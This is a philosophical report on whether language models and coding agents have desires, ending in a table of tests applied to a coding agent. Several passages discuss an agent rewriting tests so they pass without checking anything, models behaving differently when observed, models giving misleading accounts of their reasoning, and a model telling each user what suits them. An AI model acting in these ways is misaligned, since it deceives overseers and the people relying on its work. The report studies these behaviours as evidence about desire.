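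*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the argument that a model's history explains its behaviour without any need for desires. People who had desires wrote the text it learned from, so it would have learned to write "I want" whether or not it wanted anything. A model's statement that it wants something is therefore much weaker evidence that it does. In one experiment, Anthropic put a copy of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a vending machine business. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. It had no body, so nothing about it except its words corresponded to that intention.

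The same training history is a much weaker reason to doubt that the coding agent's repairs show a desire. Evolution explains why rats seek water, but we still think they want it. Likewise, training may explain how the agent came to pursue working code without showing that it has no desire for it. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people can reasonably attribute beliefs and desires to language models unless there is evidence against doing so, but should be much more careful about attributing consciousness.

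Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, places these views in a wider scheme. In the first framework, language models are mindless machines, and attributing mental states to them is both false and inappropriate. In the second, they are playing roles. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend using words like "wants" for a chatbot roughly as one would for a character in a play, to predict what it will do next. In the third, which Shevlin finds increasingly appealing, models are minimal cognitive agents with something like beliefs and desires to a limited degree.

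Shevlin's main objection to the second framework is that a role normally has a player. An actor's anger may be pretend, but the intention to seem angry is real and explains the performance. One could reply that a model assembles its roles mindlessly from scraps of human writing, like the Surrealists' game in which each player continues a story after seeing only the end of the previous contribution. Shevlin thinks this description fits untuned models, which drift between voices, better than modern assistants, which take in new information and cooperate with others. It fits the coding agent even less, because an actor can pretend to mend a car without touching the engine, but can't make a broken car run just by pretending.

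Shevlin makes room for the third framework by distinguishing deep mental states, which depend on how a system works inside, from shallow ones, which depend mostly on its behaviour. Pain is probably deep, while belief and desire are relatively shallow. Insects and mammals both see, though they detect light with different kinds of cell. Perhaps people and models can likewise both want things, though by different means. Schroeder would disagree, because he thinks desire is a natural kind.

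### Answers that change with the wording

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. A small change in how someone asks a question can make a model behave very differently, whereas a system with a goal should pursue it by different means in different circumstances. If a rat ran for water whenever the experimenter wore a white coat and for food whenever the coat was blue, no matter how thirsty or hungry it was, we would start to doubt that it wanted either.

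Grzankowski and colleagues give a general reply to arguments from inconsistency, which is that an ability can be present and still fail to show itself. They accept that inconsistency can be a reason to suspect memorisation, as when a student does well on a tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. But failures can have other causes. Language models, for example, have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few chunks rather than as separate letters. People make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though they know the Ark was Noah's.

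The idea that something blocked a model's desire helps explain failures of ability, but it is less helpful for changes of aim. If a coding agent can't find a bug because it misreads a file, it may still want to find it, as a rat may want water that it can't smell. But if a slightly different request makes the agent stop caring whether the program works, its aim has changed. One way to tell which has happened is to give the agent the missing information or tool and see whether it returns to the original goal.

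The five interventions are also harder to apply to a language model because much of its situation consists of text, whereas an experimenter can move a rat's water without telling the rat. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, and their beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. If a model is writing about a rat and a researcher adds "the water is now in the right-hand dish", this may change that rat's map or start a different story with a different rat. The problem is easier to avoid with agents that use tools, because the researcher can delete a file from a coding agent's computer without telling the agent, then wait for it to find out.

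### Bringing about what the model wanted

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, for intentions by making an outcome certain and checking whether the model's answer changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The paper concluded that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance there, since it changed its advice once one was already coming.

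The result has a simpler explanation. A first-aid leaflet could contain the same two pieces of advice, one for people who have called an ambulance and one for people who haven't, and leaflets have no intentions. To rule out that explanation, a researcher would need to see GPT-4 try various ways of getting an ambulance to someone who, for example, had no phone.

Another test is less open to this objection. The researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once, and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 suggested a long yellow fruit and asked the user to guess its name. If the user had already said they might have a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that it was a good choice, but if the user had mentioned an apple instead, it kept trying to get them to say "banana". Hardly anyone has written about how to get people to say "banana", so a list of stock responses is a less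 likely explanation. However, the goal still came from the instructions, as in the grid study.

Goldstein and Levinstein take some of their evidence from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to make a more generous offer as the first player after it had played the second. The GPT-4 version's offers stayed the same, but it asked for less as the second player after it had played the first. Goldstein and Levinstein read this as a sign that the models can reason about other players. It could also be mild instability, if earlier parts of the conversation merely shifted the model's later answers. One could check by having the model first play a game of the same length that teaches it nothing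 about the other role.

### Consistent preferences

The welfare assessment that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models suggests that language models can have some consistent preferences. Daily Nous (2025) reports that in several experimental set-ups Claude avoided tasks that could contribute to real harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical ones. Eleos AI, an organisation that studies AI welfare, carried out part of the assessment.

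Researchers can measure how coherent such preferences are. Suppose they offer a model ten tasks, two at a time, and record its choice from each of the 45 pairs. If it prefers poems to summaries and summaries to spreadsheets, it should also prefer poems to spreadsheets. The ten tasks form 120 groups of three. A model that chose at random would make circular choices in about 30 of them, while one with settled preferences would hardly ever do so. But a model that always chose the first task it read would never make circular choices if the researchers listed every pair in alphabetical order. To detect that such a model has no preference among the tasks, they need to offer each pair in both orders and in several wordings.

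A stricter test would measure how many points a model gives up to do one task instead of another. If it gives up 4 points to write a poem instead of a summary, and 3 points to write a summary instead of filling in a spreadsheet, it should give up about 7 to write a poem instead of filling in the spreadsheet. If a model merely produces text about loving poetry, there is no particular reason to expect its figures to add up this way.

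It is hard to know what would make such a choice a sacrifice for a model, though. A rat that walks further for water gets tired and loses time it could have spent eating, but losing points is a sacrifice for a model only if it wants points. The best test is probably to make the model give up progress towards another of its goals. If the coding agent has 50 steps left to finish its repairs and uses 10 of them to avoid a task it dislikes, it has at least given up something it needed for its own goal.

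Consistent choices also don't show where a preference came from or what it is for. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harm, so Claude might avoid harmful tasks out of something like habit. Observers could use the test that worked on rats, which changes the outcome but keeps the cue. For example, they could give Claude a request that sounds dangerous, along with documents from which it can work out that the request would prevent harm. If Claude works this out and still avoids the request, it is probably responding to how the request sounds.

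### Goals that come from the prompt

The coding agent has its goal because a programmer typed it in. Goldstein and Levinstein think the desires an interpretationist would attribute to such agents are therefore parasitic on their instructions. As with the household robot, the goal's origin alone shouldn't matter. The stronger worry is that the goal depends so completely on the instruction. If the programmer types "never mind", the agent drops the repair at once, and if the next message asks for a poem, it writes one just as readily.

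Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's shifting behaviour might come from one stable aim, such as pleasing the user. On this view, a model that says different things in different conversations is telling each user what suits them. Its instability would be evidence of insincerity rather than of a lack of desires.

But almost any helpful answer could count as an attempt to please the user, so testing whether this is Claude's only aim requires cases where a different aim would lead it to act differently. Claude's avoidance of harmful tasks is one, because a user who asks for help with something harmful would be more pleased to get it. If the assessment is right, pleasing the user can't be Claude's only aim.

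An agent working for a programmer could make failing tests pass by correcting the program or by rewriting the tests so that they no longer check anything. If it wants only for the tests to pass, it should take whichever way is quicker. If it wants the program to work, it should correct the program, even if the programmer would never notice. If it wants the programmer to be pleased, it should rewrite the tests only when the programmer is unlikely to find out. An observer could vary which way is quicker and how likely the programmer is to find out, run the agent many times in each condition, and compare the results.

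The agent might act differently from run to run for no reason that anyone can find. Goldstein and Levinstein report Raphaël Millière's view that current training produces only shallow tendencies, which depend on the prompt and don't come from weighing up what matters. Earlier text, fine-tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests all influence the model, and there may be no clear order of priority among them. If that is right, the agent would be best described as a patchwork of competing tendencies. People are also patchworks to some extent, but Ana's thirst competes in a fairly regular way with her wish to finish her round.

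### One agent per conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply to the instability problem is that each conversation is a separate agent. On this view, someone who asks a model for a poem in one conversation and a game of chess in another has met one agent that wants to write a good poem and another that wants to win. In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein says that he and Harvey Lederman hold this view, as does David Chalmers. Goldstein and Lederman have also asked what an interpretationist should say ChatGPT wants, which on this view can only be asked about one conversation at a time. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether mental states belong to models, to running copies of them or to single threads of conversation. They also find that researchers use the word "roleplay" in conflicting ways.

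The example of one network playing both sides at chess also favoured this view. The view explains much of the difference between conversations, but not a change of aim within one. If its defenders said that every such change produced a new agent, no evidence could count against it. We should say an agent has a desire only if it pursues the same outcome through enough changes of circumstance, and a short chat may not contain enough of them. A coding agent that works for hours runs into missing files, misleading error messages and failed attempts in a single session. The view is therefore much more plausible for agents that do long tasks than it was for chatbots that only answered questions.

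### Memory between sessions

Some agents keep records that they can use later, so they are exceptions to Goldstein and Levinstein's claim that today's agents start every session from a blank slate and therefore have no lasting beliefs or desires. The Smallville characters kept a growing record of what they had seen and planned. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also describe Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft with the standing goal of discovering and accomplishing as many different things as possible. Whenever it crafted something new, it saved the instructions in a library and used them later as steps towards harder things. A coding agent can similarly save notes on what it has tried and read them the next morning.

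Voyager's library made it better at pursuing its goal, but the goal stayed in its instructions. Notes can also carry a goal from one session to the next. If last night's session ended with the note "two tests still fail; the fault is probably in the date function", this morning's session will probably continue the repair. The model together with its notes, rather than one conversation, is then the natural candidate for what has the desire.

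An observer could test this by swapping the notes of two agents overnight. Each agent would presumably take up the other's project. A person who found someone else's diary on the desk would not adopt the plans in it, because much besides notes determines what people want. The swap would show that the notes, rather than anything more lasting in the network, determined which project each agent pursued. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept this result, since they already hold that a language agent thinks in English sentences stored in a file. But the lasting desire would then be unusually easy to remove or replace.

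### Looking inside or watching behaviour

Chalmers has proposed "propositional interpretability", which means interpreting an AI system in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires, largely by studying its internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether models have desires, because researchers have perfect access to a model's internal states but less behavioural evidence about models than about people.

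Cappelen and Dever put much less weight on what researchers find inside a model. Researchers may call a neuron a snout detector because it responds most strongly to an image that looks like a dog's snout, but that label is the researchers' interpretation. If the neurons that fired whenever you thought of Aristotle happened to form the shape of Argentina, that would not mean you were thinking about Argentina. Cappelen and Dever also argue that failing to find a mechanism proves little. Someone might speak by using shortcuts that they occasionally check against the rules of grammar, and a scan taken while they were talking would find only the shortcuts.

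These objections are stronger against relying on labels than against interventions. When researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit" in Claude, the line of poetry it was writing usually ended differently, which is hard to explain if the label reflected only the researchers' interpretation.

Attitude is harder to read than content. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a story that one of the company's models continued before any fine-tuning. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has been trying to get it for months. To continue the story, the model has to keep track of what David wants. A probe that detected "wants the job" in the model's activations would be correctly detecting David's desire, not one of the model's own.

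*What does it mean to have a mind?*, an article in pauldfr, discusses a case in which Claude began to represent stress when it discovered that it had limited resources for a task. The researchers at Anthropic did not conclude that Claude was conscious. The case is more suggestive than David's because the shortage affected Claude's own task. But Claude might represent stress merely because people in stories about shortages feel it. To show that the state worked like a desire for more resources, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken it and see whether Claude then looked more or less hard for ways to save them.

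Friedman and Duede think that readings of internal states are too fragile unless someone also studies behaviour in many contexts. They note that people can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. A defence lawyer, for instance, may take a client's innocence for granted in court but not at home. A probe might give much the same reading for acceptance as for belief, since accepted claims also guide what a person does and have to fit together. But belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

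Someone can also pursue a goal without wanting it. The lawyer works hard for an acquittal but might be relieved if the client went to prison. To test whether the coding agent is pursuing its goal in this way, an observer could vary four things that Friedman and Duede list: the model's training and standing instructions, the type of request, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. If the agent corrects the program and leaves the tests alone under all these variations, that is better evidence of a desire than any single reading of its activations.

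Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behaviour also has weaknesses as evidence. Models often give misleading accounts of how they reached an answer, and may act differently if they detect that someone is observing them. An agent that never tampered with tests while it suspected an experiment might do so at other times. Researchers would need to study behaviour to learn what an internal state does. But if they found a state that was active whenever the agent tampered, they could look for it in cases where the agent behaved well, and so learn something that its behaviour concealed.

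### Something at stake

Another reason to doubt that language models have desires is that nothing may matter to them. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract that builds on Dennett's late work, proposes that a system really cares about something only if its desires are made up of simpler desires in its parts. By this standard, programs like AlphaGo do not care about winning. The abstract suggests that the same may be true of language models, and quotes Keith Frankish's description of them as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a great deal but have almost no desires.

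The abstract contrasts a company with a club of volunteers. A company goes on trying to make a profit when it replaces an employee, but a club's aims change when it gains or loses members, because those aims come from what the members want. The coding agent is like the company, because someone could replace its underlying network with a competitor's halfway through the repair, and the new network would read the instructions and carry on. A rat's wants depend much more on its parts, as the experiment with the salt lever showed.

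A goal that depends on a single measure is also easy to fake. False figures in a spreadsheet could satisfy a company that cares only about its profits, and an agent that rewrites software tests so that they pass is doing much the same thing. Fooling a whole club is harder, because each member would have to be fooled about something different. On this view, observers can check how many independent signs of success an agent looks for before it stops. An agent that runs the tests, tries the program by hand and reads users' complaints is harder to fool than one that only runs the tests.

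It is less clear that having a desire requires parts that care. Most of us would say that a woman who hopes a stranger's operation goes well wants something, though she has nothing to gain from it. A defender of the requirement can reply that her concern for others grew out of simpler needs, but that claim is about how people come to have desires, and it might not be true of everything that has them. According to the abstract, a machine could in principle meet the requirement. In the abstract, real caring is also closely tied to having a mind, but the reasons given are at least as relevant to whether we owe a system any moral concern. A coding agent might want the tests to pass, in Stalnaker's sense, without caring at all whether they do.

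### A coding agent against each test

The table applies the report's tests to the coding agent, assuming it can save notes between sessions. The behaviour entries describe how such agents usually work, and a particular agent might do better or worse.

| Test | Result for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Does a goal help to predict what it does? | Yes. "It is trying to get the tests to pass" predicts many steps that would be hard to predict otherwise. |
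| Does the goal unify its behaviour? | Yes. It reads, edits, searches and runs programs in different situations, and these have little in common except that they help with the repair. |
| Is there a representation of the goal? | Yes in the instructions and notes. Inside the network, researchers would have to find it and show that it guides the edits. |
| Change a belief about the means | It passes. If it learns that the fault is in another file, it works on that file. |
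| Block the usual route | It usually passes, by trying another method. |
| Bring the outcome about | It passes if it checks the tests and finds that they already work. |
| Make the outcome worthless | It stops if the programmer says so. It is less certain to stop if it has to work out for itself that nobody needs the program. |
| Add a competing goal | It can balance speed against thoroughness, but the balance may shift with the wording of the request. |
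| Is the aim the same in different wordings and sessions? | Doubtful. This is the weakest point in the case for a desire. |
| Whose desire is it? | Probably that of the model together with its conversation and notes. The network alone is a poor candidate, since other requests give it other goals. |
| Does it represent itself? | In a modest way. It keeps track of which changes it has made and which tools it can use. |
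| Does it feel pleasure at the thought of success? | Nothing in its behaviour settles this. |
| Does its own representation of success drive its learning? | Not in the network, whose connections stay fixed while it works. Its notes can change what it does next time, which is at most a distant relative of reward-based learning. |
| Do its parts have wants of their own? | Apparently not. |
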